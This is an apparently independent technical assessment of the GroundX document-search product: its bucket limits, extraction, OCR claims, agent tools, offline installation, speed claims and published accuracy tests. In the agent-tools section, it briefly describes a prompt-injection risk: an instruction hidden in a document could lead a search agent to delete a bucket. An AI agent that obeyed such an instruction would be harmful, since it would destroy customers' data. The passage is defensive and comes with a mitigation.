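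GroundX's reranker considers only a limited number of candidates. Customers store documents in "buckets" and can search several at once as a group, but GroundX divides the limit among them. If the limit were 100, four buckets would get 25 places each and twenty would get five. If an insurer kept a separate bucket for every branch office and searched them all together, the right passage might be dropped before the reranker scored it. EyeLevel recommends searching no more than about four buckets at once.

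EyeLevel advises using few buckets and giving each document labels, such as a folder or access tier, that searches can filter by. These filters could also enforce each user's permissions, but the customer's application has to send the right filter, because EyeLevel's standard API access has neither role-based access control nor single sign-on. If a programmer forgets the filter in one part of the application, users of that part can search everything in the bucket.

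### The answer

GroundX returns up to 20 results by default, along with one block of text that contains the rewritten passages and their metadata. The customer's application sends this block to the language model with the question. Red Hat lists hosted models from OpenAI and Google as compatible, as well as self-hosted models such as Llama and Mistral.

In the insurer's case, the model has to work out that six weeks is more than 30 days and answer $1,000. If it fails to apply that condition, the employee gets the wrong amount even when GroundX has supplied the right passage. The answer also depends on the model's instructions. EyeLevel's *Prompting and Integration* advises customers to specify what the model should do when evidence is missing, but the sample code in the *Search Tutorial* just tells it to "Get response from this data". An application that copied this line would give the model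 no instruction to decline when the search had found nothing useful.

The model normally works from GroundX's description of a page rather than the page itself. For tables and figures, GroundX can also return a cropped image, which an application could pass to a vision-language model as a second source. This would cost more per question but could catch errors such as a swapped arrow or a number in the wrong column. Some other systems search page images directly.

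Each result comes with a link to the source file. These links are public and don't expire unless the customer changes the policy. Anyone who has a link and can reach the server can open the document without logging in. EyeLevel offers a protected mode, but it requires a compatible server, so a customer should confirm that the protection works before uploading anything sensitive.

### Whether the search uses vectors

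EyeLevel has given conflicting accounts of its search. In the 2024 talk, Fletcher said "we don't use vector databases at all" and described a search across several fields of the semantic object, followed by a reranker. Warfield's *Do Vector Databases Lose Accuracy at Scale?* (2024) goes further, stating that "There are no vectors used in this approach." An older product page, EyeLevel's *GroundX APIs for high performance RAG*, promised results that "leave vectors in the dust".

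EyeLevel's *Concepts*, a documentation page archived on 19 September 2024, described "a proprietary combined vector and semantic approach". By February 2025, EyeLevel's self-hosting instructions, *GroundX On-Prem/On-Cloud Kubernetes Infrastructure As Code*, described text and vector search with a reranker, as the current documentation does. The product page adds "micro graph search", but EyeLevel does not define the term there or mention it in its current description of search.

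Fletcher's sentence is easier to reconcile with the rest, because a company that keeps its vectors in OpenSearch, a general search engine, could say that it doesn't use a vector database. That distinction can't explain Warfield's sentence.

A change of version might explain this. Warfield's article is dated 5 October 2024, after the archived documentation, but the dates on EyeLevel's site are unreliable. The article describes the three-system comparison as earlier research, even though EyeLevel dates that comparison 26 October. So Warfield may have tested GroundX before it had vectors. There is also some evidence that the design changed, because the 2024 documentation describes X-Ray data as stored in the search database, while the current documentation describes it as stored in a separate file outside the database.

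The confusion may also come from differences between editions, because the self-hosting instructions mention "more performant and closed source versions" available on request. Old sales language probably explains some of it too. EyeLevel's *In-Depth Exploration of GroundX Search*, a guide archived in June 2026, still criticised other products for their "vectorized searches" long after EyeLevel had documented vector search in its own product.

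The current product uses vectors, but it is unclear whether the version EyeLevel tested in 2024 did. Warfield attributes GroundX's steadiness in large collections to the absence of vectors, which can't explain how the current version performs. A buyer relying on the 2024 results could ask EyeLevel which version produced them and whether anyone has repeated the tests since.

### Extracting fields from documents

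Some customers want the same few values from every document, in a form another program can use, rather than answers to questions. EyeLevel's *Extract Data from Documents* explains how to extract these values from a utility bill. GroundX returns the account number, due date, amount due and service address as JSON.

The customer lists the fields in a settings file. Each field needs a description, one to three labels likely to appear near it, instructions for choosing or formatting the value, and a type, such as text or number. GroundX then goes through the document in passes that cover a chunk, a section or the whole document at a time. Different chunks may yield different values for the same field. A bill might show $128.55 as the amount due on one page and last month's balance on another. A "reconcile" task combines the candidates, a "qa" task checks them and a "save" task writes the result.

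EyeLevel's *GroundX for Extraction* describes the system as around ten specialised agents that work on each document. Customers can switch them on or off and change their instructions. Some turn tables and pictures into structured data, some repair errors by comparing a value with nearby content, and some use the document's summary to resolve ambiguities. EyeLevel does not name them all, and it's unclear whether they include the eight tasks its guide names for different kinds of data. In one sample configuration, the individual charges on a bill go from "reconcile" to "save" without a check, so customers who copy it may want to consider adding one.

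To promote extraction, EyeLevel cites a company that processes utility bills in more than 1,000 layouts and takes 120 fields from each. The company previously needed a template for every layout to record where each value appeared. When GroundX misses a value, the guide tells customers to add the document's exact labels, so GroundX does need some configuration despite EyeLevel's claim of "no format-specific configuration at all". Listing labels is still much less work than making a template, and the labels keep working when a supplier moves the total elsewhere on the page.

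Long documents can require many model calls because a chunk-level pass calls a model once for every chunk. Three such passes over a 700-chunk file would make 2,100 calls. EyeLevel suggests switching to page-sized sections for broad passes when the estimated number of calls approaches 2,000.

Customers can also set individual steps to use their own language model. When they later update the settings, GroundX restores the default for anything the update leaves out, so changing only a workflow's name could switch a step back to the default model without the customer noticing. That would be a serious mistake for a customer that chose an in-house model to keep documents on its own network.

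### Whether GroundX uses OCR

EyeLevel's parsing guide, *GroundX Ingest for Parsing*, describes OCR as part of GroundX. The current version contains the line "OCR extracts text", and an earlier version included the phrase "Advanced OCR processes". On its extraction page, however, EyeLevel promises "No OCR layer" and contrasts GroundX with older systems that turn the page into plain text first.

These also don't seem to be two separate products. The extraction guide tells customers to upload files with "full" processing, the same setting that produces X-Ray, and EyeLevel lists OCR as a step in X-Ray. The guide also contains a rule that makes sense mainly for text from OCR. When GroundX checks whether two records belong together, it treats 0 and O as the same character, and does the same for 1, I and L, and for 8 and B. EyeLevel calls this an "OCR-confusable" comparison. The rule lets GroundX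 match a meter number that it read correctly on one page and misread on another. It could also merge the records of two different meters numbered 4B1 and 481, unless another field used in the comparison tells them apart.

"No OCR layer" most likely means that customers don't have to buy and maintain a separate OCR stage, with its templates and human reviewers. It is unclear whether the extraction agents work from OCR text, page images or both. An agent that has only the text can't correct a digit that OCR misread, while one that also has the image might. Customers with poor scans or handwritten forms therefore have reason to ask EyeLevel which agents receive the image.

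### GroundX as a tool for other agents

Red Hat describes three ways to build GroundX into an application. The application can search GroundX for every question a user asks, run searches automatically to produce reports, or offer GroundX as a tool to an AI agent, which decides when to search. An agent can combine several searches to answer a complicated question, but it can also skip the search and answer from what its model learned in training. An insurer that wants every answer about cover to come from the booklet should have the application search GroundX for every question.

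Agents connect to GroundX through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling outside tools. EyeLevel's *GroundX MCP Integration Guide* describes an earlier version that offered agents a single tool, for search. Either the agent specified which bucket or documents to search, or an administrator set them on the server. EyeLevel recommended setting them on the server when every query should stay within one customer's files.

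The current version offers much more. EyeLevel's *Connect Hosted GroundX MCP Tools* lists 12 default tools that let an agent add documents, check their progress, create buckets and search. Four more tools are always present and let it find and run other operations, including deleting a bucket.

GroundX gives an agent "read", "write" or "ingest" rights, but a read-only agent can't search. It can list buckets and groups and check whether the service is running. Searching requires the "write" right because of how GroundX sends searches, and under EyeLevel's published rules that right also covers deleting a bucket. An agent that only needs to look things up may therefore also be able to erase the collection, and someone could hide an instruction in a document telling it to do so.

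A customer can avoid this by keeping the GroundX key in its own application. The agent sends a search request to the application, which adds the user's filter, calls GroundX, and returns only the retrieved passages to the agent.

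## Installing GroundX without an internet connection

According to EyeLevel's self-hosting instructions from February 2025, GroundX needs no external dependencies "when running". However, EyeLevel's current installation guides, *GroundX On-Prem on OpenShift* and *GroundX On-Prem on AWS*, both start with downloading files from GitHub, and neither explains how to install GroundX on a network that can't reach GitHub. The customer has to collect everything on a connected machine and transfer it to the isolated network.

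GroundX runs on Kubernetes as a set of packaged programs called containers, which restart automatically if they fail. Containers run in units called pods, and Kubernetes assigns each pod to a machine in a group called a cluster. OpenShift is Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes.

### The parts and the machines they need

EyeLevel sorts the pods into five groups. Three of them need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

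| Group | Work | GPU memory, February 2025 | GPU memory, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpu_layout` | Finding text, tables and figures on a page | 16 GB | 8 GB |
| `gpu_summary` | Describing what is on the page | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| `gpu_ranker` | Reordering search results | 48 GB | 8 GB |
| `cpu_memory` | Database, search engine, file storage, parts of ingest | None | None |
| `cpu_only` | Lighter services | None | None |

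EyeLevel doesn't explain why the reranker's share fell so far. The older setup ran 14 copies of the reranker on each 16 GB GPU, so the larger figure probably allowed for many people searching at once.

The other requirements fell too, from a total of 35 processor cores and 116 GB of RAM to about 10 cores and 20 GB. The new figures look like a bare minimum, because they allot 2.5 GB to the whole `cpu_memory` group, while the older instructions allow up to 4 GB for a single pod in that group. The older figures are safer for anything beyond a trial.

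Neither set leaves much room for the customer's own files. If each scanned page takes up 100 KB, five million pages need 500 GB, not counting backups.

### Installation in order

The machines need x86-64 processors, the usual kind in servers, and NVIDIA GPUs with CUDA 12 or later, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its chips. On OpenShift, the administrator first installs Node Feature Discovery, which detects each machine's hardware, and the NVIDIA GPU Operator, which sets up the drivers. On other clusters, GroundX's setup script installs the GPU Operator unless the setting `cluster.has_nvidia` is true. A site without internet access should install the operator from local copies and then set this to true, because otherwise the script will probably try to download the operator.

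Next, the administrator labels the machines. Each GroundX pod runs only on a machine with the right label and will wait indefinitely if there isn't one. One large machine can have all five labels.

Many of the pods need disk space that survives a restart, so the administrator names one of the cluster's storage types in the settings file, `operator/env.tfvars`. GroundX also depends on five services that the standard installation creates inside the cluster: MySQL as the database, Redis for temporary data, Kafka for queuing work, OpenSearch for search and MinIO for storing files. Some organisations would rather use databases they already maintain and back up. The two guides don't cover this, so these customers would need to ask EyeLevel whether they can.

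The same settings file holds the administrator's key, user name and email address. The customer should replace the example values, including the database passwords, before running `operator/setup`, which installs everything using Terraform and Helm. Terraform builds systems from written settings, and Helm installs Kubernetes programs from packages called charts.

Installation and removal are both worth practising on a connected test cluster. EyeLevel tells customers to run the removal commands one at a time and in order, because it has seen inconsistent results when a script runs them together.

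Once GroundX is running, an application needs its internal address and a key to connect. EyeLevel's sample code uses the administrator's key over plain `http`, so the key and the documents cross the internal network unencrypted. A customer with sensitive files should encrypt these connections, using certificates that its own machines trust.

The insurer could now load its policy booklet, wait for ingest to finish and search for the water-damage deductible on the Plus plan. The results should include both the $500 deductible and the $1,000 deductible for empty homes. Someone should also open the source link from an ordinary employee's computer, since a link can work on the server but fail on other machines. EyeLevel lists further checks for the protected mode, which restricts these links. One is whether files already in the system are protected.

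Some customers already have a search system and want GroundX only to read documents. EyeLevel's *Choose Your GroundX Path* describes an ingest-only mode for them, which leaves out the search services.

### What could still connect to the outside

An administrator can configure GroundX to use OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure for summaries and Google for OCR. Any of these options sends document content off-site during ingest, even if every search runs locally. The two installation guides don't cover these options, so an engineer should look for them in the settings of the exact version the customer plans to install.

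| Possible connection | What it would send or fetch | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries from OpenAI or Azure | Content of pages, tables and figures | GroundX's summary model on a local GPU |
| OCR from Google | Page images | An OCR engine inside the cluster |
| Answers from a hosted language model | Questions and retrieved passages | A model on the customer's own GPUs |
| An AI agent or EyeLevel's hosted tools | Instructions, questions and search results | A local agent and a local tool server |
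| Online software registries | Containers, charts and drivers | An internal registry |
| GroundX's client library | Questions and uploaded files | The same library, set to the internal address |

Replacing Google's OCR may change the quality of the extracted text. The guides don't name the local engine, so customers with poor scans should ask which one they will get and test it on their worst scans.

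The model that writes the answers needs GPUs beyond those in EyeLevel's figures. Warfield (2025), in *Build Secure and Accurate RAG for Regulated Industries on OpenShift with GroundX*, recommends running it on OpenShift AI, Red Hat's add-on for training and serving models. As a rough guide to size, Red Hat's *Centralize company knowledge with an Enterprise RAG Chatbot* runs Llama models of three or eight billion parameters on one 24 GB GPU, and a 70-billion-parameter model on two A100s, which are larger data-centre GPUs.

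The client library connects to EyeLevel's cloud by default, and it is easy to forget to replace that address with the internal one. On an air-gapped network, the call would then fail, but on an on-premises network with internet access, it could send a question or a file to EyeLevel's servers before they rejected the key.

Local agents need their own login arrangements too, because the browser sign-in for EyeLevel's hosted tools doesn't work for a self-hosted installation.

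Warfield also lists "single data egress" among GroundX's security features. This may just mean that data leaves GroundX only through its programming interface, but the article doesn't define the phrase. A customer should ask where the data goes when it leaves.

### Carrying the software across

Kubernetes normally downloads container images (packaged programs) from an online registry. A closed site runs its own registry, filled with copies of those images. In *NMC Launchpad (air-gapped)*, an installation guide for an NVIDIA product, the cluster redirects every image request to the local registry, so nobody has to edit the addresses. In *Air gapped*, from the software vendor Juno FX, the administrator downloads a Helm chart on a connected machine, copies it to the closed site and changes its settings to point to the internal registry.

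Both methods should work for GroundX if the customer has a complete list of its images. EyeLevel's guides don't include one, so the customer has to request one. The list should give each image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Staff scan the files for malware on the connected side, carry them over on approved media, and recalculate the digests to confirm that nothing changed on the way.

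EyeLevel doesn't specify whether GroundX's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are inside the container images or whether a pod downloads them when it first starts. Poolside, another company whose AI models run on customers' machines, keeps its weights in local file storage, apart from the containers. If GroundX's pods download the weights, a system prepared on a connected network might work for months after being moved to an air-gapped one, because it already had the files. It would then fail when a machine broke down and Kubernetes started the pod on a new one that didn't have them.

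The customer also needs the right licence. EyeLevel offers a free edition for non-commercial use and for companies to try before buying. The AWS guide calls this edition "open source", a term that usually implies permission for commercial use, so the customer's lawyers should read the licence. The paid edition adds faster ingest and search, "unlimited scale", better models, updates and support, so a company that tries only the free edition may underrate the paid one. If the paid edition checks its licence online, an air-gapped customer needs a version that doesn't, and should find out what happens when the licence expires.

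Customers bring updates into the air-gapped system the same way they brought in the first installation. If an update goes wrong, Helm can roll back to an earlier version, but it doesn't restore the contents of the database or the search index, so customers need to back those up before updating. An update that changes the embedding model takes more work because vectors from different models aren't comparable. GroundX would have to process the whole collection again, or at least recalculate every vector. EyeLevel should warn customers before they install such an update.

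### Testing that nothing leaves

An air-gapped network has no outside connection. The best place to find out what GroundX would send if it had one is a separate test cluster that holds only invented documents.

1. Install GroundX from the transferred copies alone, behind a firewall that blocks and records every outgoing connection. Record name lookups as well, because they reveal which outside service a program wanted to reach and can carry data themselves.
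2. Try to open an outside website from inside a GroundX pod. If the attempt doesn't appear in the record, the monitoring is faulty.
3. Upload scans, tables and flow charts, so that both OCR and the summary model have work to do. Run short searches and some of more than 30 words, extract some fields and generate answers.
4. Delete the pods and start them on a machine that has never run them. This shows whether they need to download anything.
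5. Leave the system on for at least a week to catch scheduled update or licence checks.

GroundX passes if everything works and the record contains only the deliberate attempt from step 2. If everything works but the firewall also blocked other connections, the engineers need to trace each one, because it would succeed on a network with looser rules.

A clean test result can't rule out a connection that only a rare event would trigger. Physical separation prevents such a connection. A private-cloud customer doesn't have that separation, so they should keep the firewall's block in place permanently and repeat the test after each update.

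### What the Red Hat partnership means

In the July announcement, Valantor called GroundX "an official Red Hat OpenShift AI quickstart partner" and presented this as validation by an industry leader. Red Hat describes quickstarts as "portable, AI-centric demos" on the project's GitHub page, *AI quickstart*. Customers can install these working examples to see what Red Hat's platform can do. Partners and outside programmers help develop them, according to Red Hat's *Introducing AI quickstarts*.

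The document chatbot mentioned above is one of these quickstarts, though it doesn't use GroundX. Red Hat warns that it hasn't tested the chatbot on every supported configuration. The installer prompts for an access token for Hugging Face, an online library of models, and setup takes 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how many models it has to download. As written, the chatbot wouldn't install on an air-gapped network. A GroundX quickstart could be different, but not every quickstart can be installed offline.

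Red Hat has two formal levels of approval for partners' products, "certified" and "partner validated". Red Hat tests certified products with the partner, against criteria that include security, support and how well the product works with Red Hat's platform. For a partner validated product, the partner sets the criteria and runs the tests. Red Hat (2025) states in its guide for partners that it "does not test the partner's product, its functionality, or its performance". The partner can also tick a box to extend the validation to future minor versions of OpenShift, which it can't have tested yet.

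If something breaks in a certified product, Red Hat and the partner provide support jointly. With a validated product, Red Hat still fixes faults in its own platform, but the customer depends on the partner for the rest.

Red Hat's *GroundX* is a product listing in the company's catalogue, and either level is enough for a listing. EyeLevel's marketing page about the partnership, *GroundX on Red Hat AI Enterprise*, doesn't mention certification. A buyer should ask which level GroundX has and which versions of GroundX and OpenShift it covers. Neither level measures how accurately GroundX reads documents.

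### How fast it can read

According to the GroundX page in Red Hat's catalogue, "modest GPUs" can ingest nearly one million pages a month, and a single A100 can ingest more than 150 million. The page doesn't describe a test behind either figure. Partners write the questions and answers in their own catalogue listings, so both figures probably come from EyeLevel.

Measurements of other document-reading models show roughly how many pages one GPU can process. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) reported that their model, built at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, could process more than 200,000 pages a day on one A100. Shortly afterwards, the French company LightOn reported 5.71 pages a second for its small model LightOnOCR-1B on an H100, a newer and faster GPU.

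| System | Pages a second | Pages a day | Time for 5 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundX, "modest GPUs" (claimed) | 0.4 | 33,000 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-OCR, one A100 | 2.3 | 200,000 | 25 days |
| LightOnOCR-1B, one H100 | 5.7 | 493,000 | 10 days |
| GroundX, one A100 (claimed) | 58 | 5 million | 1 day |

The lower GroundX figure is believable. EyeLevel's default setup on AWS in 2025 had six GPU machines, with room for four copies of the summary model. If "modest GPUs" means a similar setup, each copy would have about ten seconds to process each page.

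The A100 figure is not plausible for the whole of ingest. It is 25 times DeepSeek's rate on the same type of GPU, and GroundX does more to each page than transcribe it. If its models generated just 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per page, the A100 would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second while also analysing the images. The smaller version of the A100 also has too little memory to hold the layout and summary models together, which need 48 GB according to the November 2026 guide.

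In February 2025, EyeLevel said its models had ingested over two billion tokens in total. At 500 tokens a page, that is about four million pages, which one A100 running at the claimed speed would process in less than a day. The catalogue figure could be a typo, or it could cover only the layout step, which draws boxes but doesn't produce text. Software has become faster since 2025, but a buyer should see a test before planning around 150 million pages.

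The lower figure can also mislead, because it leaves little room for a backlog. The health insurer in the earlier example receives 3,000 documents a day. At ten pages each, that is 30,000 pages, or 90% of the modest setup's daily capacity. Processing an archive of five million pages with the remaining capacity would take about four years. The insurer would need roughly six times the hardware to clear the archive in a month while keeping up with new documents.

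The insurer could rent extra GPUs for that month in a private cloud, but at an air-gapped site it would have to buy them or wait longer. Before ordering anything, it should time a few thousand of its own pages on the GPUs it plans to use, with the same mix of scans, tables and plain text as the archive.

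## What EyeLevel's published accuracy tests show

EyeLevel has run and published three accuracy tests of GroundX. The first two, from 2024, compare GroundX with tools that developers assemble themselves. The third, from 2025, uses DocBench, a public benchmark that comes with human scores. The 2024 tests used OpenAI's GPT-4, a hosted model, to write the answers, so a customer at an air-gapped site would be running GroundX with a model that those tests didn't include.

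### Questions about tax documents

For the first test, Warfield loaded 1,146 pages of public PDFs from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte into three systems and asked each one 92 questions. The systems were GroundX, LlamaIndex, and a combination of the LangChain programming library and the Pinecone vector database. About a third of the questions depended on text, a third on tables and a third on figures. EyeLevel's co-founder Neil Katz (2025) explains in *How to Evaluate RAG?* that people wrote the questions to resemble real ones and took the expected answers from the documents.

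GroundX scored 97.83%. Warfield's percentages for each type of question correspond to these numbers of right answers:

| System | Text (31 questions) | Tables (30) | Figures (31) | All (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundX | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 (98%) |
| LangChain/Pinecone | 26 | 12 | 21 | 59 (64%) |
| LlamaIndex | 18 | 16 | 7 | 41 (45%) |

EyeLevel's headline claim was that GroundX beat LangChain/Pinecone by 53% and LlamaIndex by 120%. Those are relative gains. GroundX's score of 97.8% is 1.53 times LangChain/Pinecone's 64.1%. In percentage points, the leads are 34 and 53. EyeLevel's product page, *Enterprise-Grade RAG*, still had the claim "50% more accurate than other RAG frameworks" in May 2026. Someone who read that as percentage points would think the other frameworks answered fewer than half the questions correctly, which was true only of LlamaIndex.

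Ninety-two questions are a small sample, so GroundX's true rate on questions like these could differ from 97.83%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 90 right out of 92, the range is about 92% to 99%. GroundX might therefore get one in 13 similar questions wrong, rather than the one in 46 it got wrong in the test. The perfect result on tables comes from only 30 questions, so the true rate could still be 89%.

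The rivals' ranges are 54% to 73% and 35% to 55%, both well below GroundX's. GroundX's lead is too large to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

The interval doesn't account for bias, which is possible because EyeLevel chose the documents, wrote the questions and graded the answers. Warfield doesn't mention hiding from the graders which system had produced which answer. Some answers took judgement to grade. For example, one question asked how a tax definition of "plant" had changed. The definition lists things that don't count as plant, and the change removed intangible assets from the list and added any asset the Minister specifies. GroundX's answer gave the old and new lists, but its summary of the change mentioned only the addition. The graders passed it, which seems fair, though a stricter grader might not have. Each question is worth 1.1 percentage points, so a few generous decisions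 wouldn't change the ranking.

The mix of questions matters more. EyeLevel chose documents full of tables and diagrams, which GroundX's vision model is meant to handle. On text alone, GroundX led LangChain/Pinecone by 13 points. If 80% of the questions were about text and the rest were split evenly between tables and figures, the same accuracy on each type would give GroundX 97% and LangChain/Pinecone 78%, a lead of 19 points instead of 34.

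### The same questions in a larger collection

For the second test, Warfield and Fletcher ran the 92 questions on larger and larger collections. Each contained the same 310 pages of relevant documents plus filler from unrelated ones. EyeLevel's *How We Approach Testing* gives the four sizes as 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pages. LangChain and LlamaIndex both used Pinecone this time, and people graded the answers. At 100,000 pages, GroundX had lost 2% of its accuracy and the rivals had lost 10–12%.

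On 92 questions, a 2% loss is about two answers. The rivals' 10–12% loss would be nine to eleven answers if Warfield meant percentage points, or six or seven if the loss was relative to LangChain/Pinecone's earlier 64%. The article doesn't specify which, but the first test's headline figures were relative.

EyeLevel described this as "6X less accuracy degradation at scale than Pinecone", which is 12 divided by 2. If GroundX had missed one more question, the ratio would have been below four, and if it had missed one fewer, about eleven. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a difference of one question is normal, and Warfield reports no repeat runs.

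It's plausible that the rivals lost more, since every added page is another chance for the search to pick the wrong passage. The size of the gap is harder to trust, for several reasons:

- **Old embeddings.** The rivals used OpenAI's `text-embedding-ada-002`, which dates from 2022. OpenAI had released successors in January 2024, months before EyeLevel published the test.
- **Basic setups.** Warfield calls the rivals' method "naive" RAG. More advanced methods "had little impact on performance", according to Warfield, who left the evidence for a later article.
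- **Uneven parsing.** LangChain's document reader was so slow that Warfield used its detailed mode only for the relevant pages and a fast mode for the filler. Detailed reading of all 100,000 pages would have taken an estimated 31 days instead of eight hours.

The parsing shortcut could have helped or hurt LangChain. Fast mode might have extracted little text from scanned filler pages, leaving less irrelevant text for the search to return. But it might also have misread tables and cluttered the search with fragments. Either way, GroundX processed the filler with its own software, so the systems weren't searching the same text.

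The filler also made the test easier than searching many customers' files, because pages from miscellaneous documents are unlikely to resemble a Deloitte tax guide very closely, while an insurer's hundred thousand claims files look much alike. EyeLevel promises on its product page that precision will hold steady "across millions of pages", but the largest collection in the test had 100,000. (Katz gives the filler alone as 999,000 pages, probably a slip for 99,000.) The version of GroundX that EyeLevel tested in 2024 may also have worked differently from the current one, since accounts of how its search works conflict.

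### How much an untuned rival can exaggerate a lead

In the first test, Warfield used "the most straightforward setup" of each product and described the result as a comparison of user experience rather than of the underlying technology. In the second, the engineers improved LangChain's parsing only enough to make the test feasible. Because GroundX is a finished product and LangChain is a set of parts, comparing default settings is reasonable for a customer with no engineers to adjust those parts. A bank with its own data team would want to know how the rivals perform after a few weeks of engineering work.

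That work can make a very large difference. On WixQA, a set of expert-written questions about real help articles, Salesforce's document-search product went from 62.5% to 92.5% without new code or a newly trained model, as Patnaik, Varma and Muktinutalapati (2026), in *Improve Enterprise RAG Accuracy in Data 360*, report. They changed three things:

| Setting | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
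| Chunks retrieved per question | 10 | 30 |
| Instructions to the language model | Generic | Written for the subject |

Longer chunks keep a procedure or table in one piece, and retrieving more of them makes the right passage more likely to reach the model. If another product scored 97.8% on the same questions, its maker could call it 56% more accurate than Salesforce's was before the changes, but only 6% more accurate than Salesforce's was afterwards.

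Salesforce sells this product, and Patnaik and colleagues don't describe holding out separate questions for the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting the settings to the test. Help articles are also mostly text, while LangChain/Pinecone lost most of its points on tables and figures.

A second Salesforce result is closer to EyeLevel's test. On office PDFs with tables, charts and formulas, Salesforce's product started at 65%, almost the same as LangChain/Pinecone's 64% in EyeLevel's test. Better parsing raised it to 84.4%. Adding generated metadata and likely questions to every chunk, much as GroundX does in its semantic objects, raised it to 86.8%. The same gain for LangChain/Pinecone on the Deloitte questions would have cut GroundX's lead from 34 points to about 12, and the 30-point gain from WixQA would have cut it to about 4.

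Neither figure is a forecast, since the documents and products differ. But the PDF result supports part of EyeLevel's case, because most of the improvement came from reading the page properly, which EyeLevel says other tools neglect. A customer can buy GroundX for its page reading or add a better parser to another system.

### DocBench and the human score

In DocBench, a system answers questions about one PDF at a time, so the benchmark tests reading more than searching a large collection. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2025, *DOCBENCH*) built it from 229 research papers, annual reports, government and legal publications, and newspaper front pages. GPT-4 models drafted most of the 1,102 questions, and human annotators wrote about 350. A language model compares each answer with the expected one and marks it right or wrong.

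*GroundX Achieves Superhuman Performance in Document Comprehension on DocBench* (Warfield, 2025) reports 84.4% accuracy on questions about tables and figures and 52% on unanswerable questions, where the system should reply that the document doesn't contain the answer. The other scores in the table come from Zou and colleagues, and the question counts are calculated from the shares they give.

| | Text | Tables and figures | Metadata | Unanswerable |
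|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 412 | 308 | 258 | 124 |
| People | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| GroundX | Best (claimed) | 84.4% | Left out | 52% |
| GPT-4 with file upload | 87.9% | 74.7% | 50.8% | 37.1% |
| KimiChat | 87.6% | 65.3% | 50.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.8% | 64.6% | 54.3% | 58.9% |

Taken together, GroundX's results don't fit the description "superhuman." On tables and figures, GroundX beat the human score by 1.1 points, or three to four questions. The 95% interval for its score is about 80% to 88%, so the result puts GroundX level with people. On text, several systems had already passed the human score in 2024. On unanswerable questions, GroundX scored 30 points lower than people.

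GroundX's ten-point lead over GPT-4 on tables and figures is more substantial, but the competing systems tested are from 2024. Newer language models do much better on DocBench. In *DocDancer*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran one document-reading agent with different models. It scored 73.5% overall with GPT-4o and 85.5% with GPT-5.2, while humans scored 81.2%. These overall scores aren't comparable with GroundX's score on one type of question, but they show that changing only the model can add 12 points.

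GroundX has no comparable total because Warfield left out questions on subjects such as word counts, treating them as outside GroundX's scope. These questions belong to Zou and colleagues' metadata category, which makes up 23.4% of the benchmark and was a weak spot for the rivals too. Leaving out word counts is reasonable, since few people would buy GroundX to count words. But the category also includes questions such as who a paper's last author is or which page introduces a subject, and a claims handler could easily ask something similar about a medical report.

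Zou and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the questions without the files. It got 40.8% of the text questions right, but only 8.1% of those on tables and figures. A high score on text may therefore depend heavily on what the model learned in training, so the score on tables and figures is better evidence of how well GroundX reads documents.

### Answers that weren't in the document

Warfield argues that the 52% is too low because the judge, the language model that graded the answers, made mistakes. As evidence, Warfield reviews six answers that the judge marked wrong, all to unanswerable questions, and concludes that only one was wrong. The last column below applies a stricter rule, that an answer must come from the document.

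| Question | GroundX's answer | Warfield's view | Right if answers must come from the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Toyota sees the role of cars in society | The document has no information on this | Right | Yes |
| Whether the Emergencies Act received assent on a given date | Yes | True, though perhaps not in the document | No |
| Page of the first table | Page 3 | Wrong | No |
| The document's revision date | Blank, apart from a stray "5." | Right, because it gives no date | No |
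| What certain language-processing systems don't need | A general description | True, though perhaps not in the document | No |
| Page where the section on Brazilian law starts | Page 13 | Right, and the expected answer is wrong | Yes |

The judge clearly made a mistake on the Toyota question. The test had GroundX answer questions in numbered batches, and the stray number at the start of the answer may have caused the mistake. On Brazil, GroundX appears to have found an error in the benchmark. The case for the blank answer is weaker, since the judge's instructions award no marks for an empty answer, and a user can't tell from a blank whether the information is missing or the system has failed.

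The answers about the Emergencies Act and the language-processing systems matter most to a GroundX customer. Both may be true, but if they came from the model's training, they aren't grounded in the documents. For example, an employee might ask whether the insurer's Plus plan covers a burst pipe in a detached garage when the booklet doesn't mention garages. The model might answer that home policies usually cover this. That could be true of most insurers but wrong for this one, and the employee would have no page to check it against.

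By Warfield's count, the judge was wrong about five of the six. If it made mistakes at that rate on all the unanswerable questions it marked wrong, GroundX's score would rise from 52% to 92%. If it was wrong about only two of the six, the same calculation gives 68%, still below the human score. Six answers are far too few to settle this, since two mistakes in six are compatible with a score anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

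GroundX isn't solely responsible for these failures, because clearer instructions might have stopped the language model from adding outside knowledge. A system can also score well on unanswerable questions by declining to answer too often. Gemma, a small model in Zou and colleagues' test, got 77.4% of those questions right but only 34.6% of all questions.

### The estimate of 90–95%

Warfield found "similar evaluation errors" among the text, table and figure questions and estimated that GroundX's real accuracy was closer to 90–95%. According to the article, this estimate fits EyeLevel's internal tests, but the article doesn't list the errors or give the number of answers reread.

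GroundX's 84.4% means the judge accepted 260 of its 308 answers. Its accuracy would be 90% if the judge wrongly rejected about 17 of the other 48, and 95% if it wrongly rejected about 33. Both figures assume that all 260 accepted answers were right, and Warfield describes no similar check of them. If 5% of them were wrong, GroundX would lose 13 correct answers, which would cancel most of the rise to 90%.

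Warfield looked only at the rejected answers because, in EyeLevel's experience, judges reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Katz, however, wrote that language models "can't be trusted to grade their own homework" and put their grading errors at 15–20%, in both directions. EyeLevel repeats that range in its documentation and recommends that people do the scoring.

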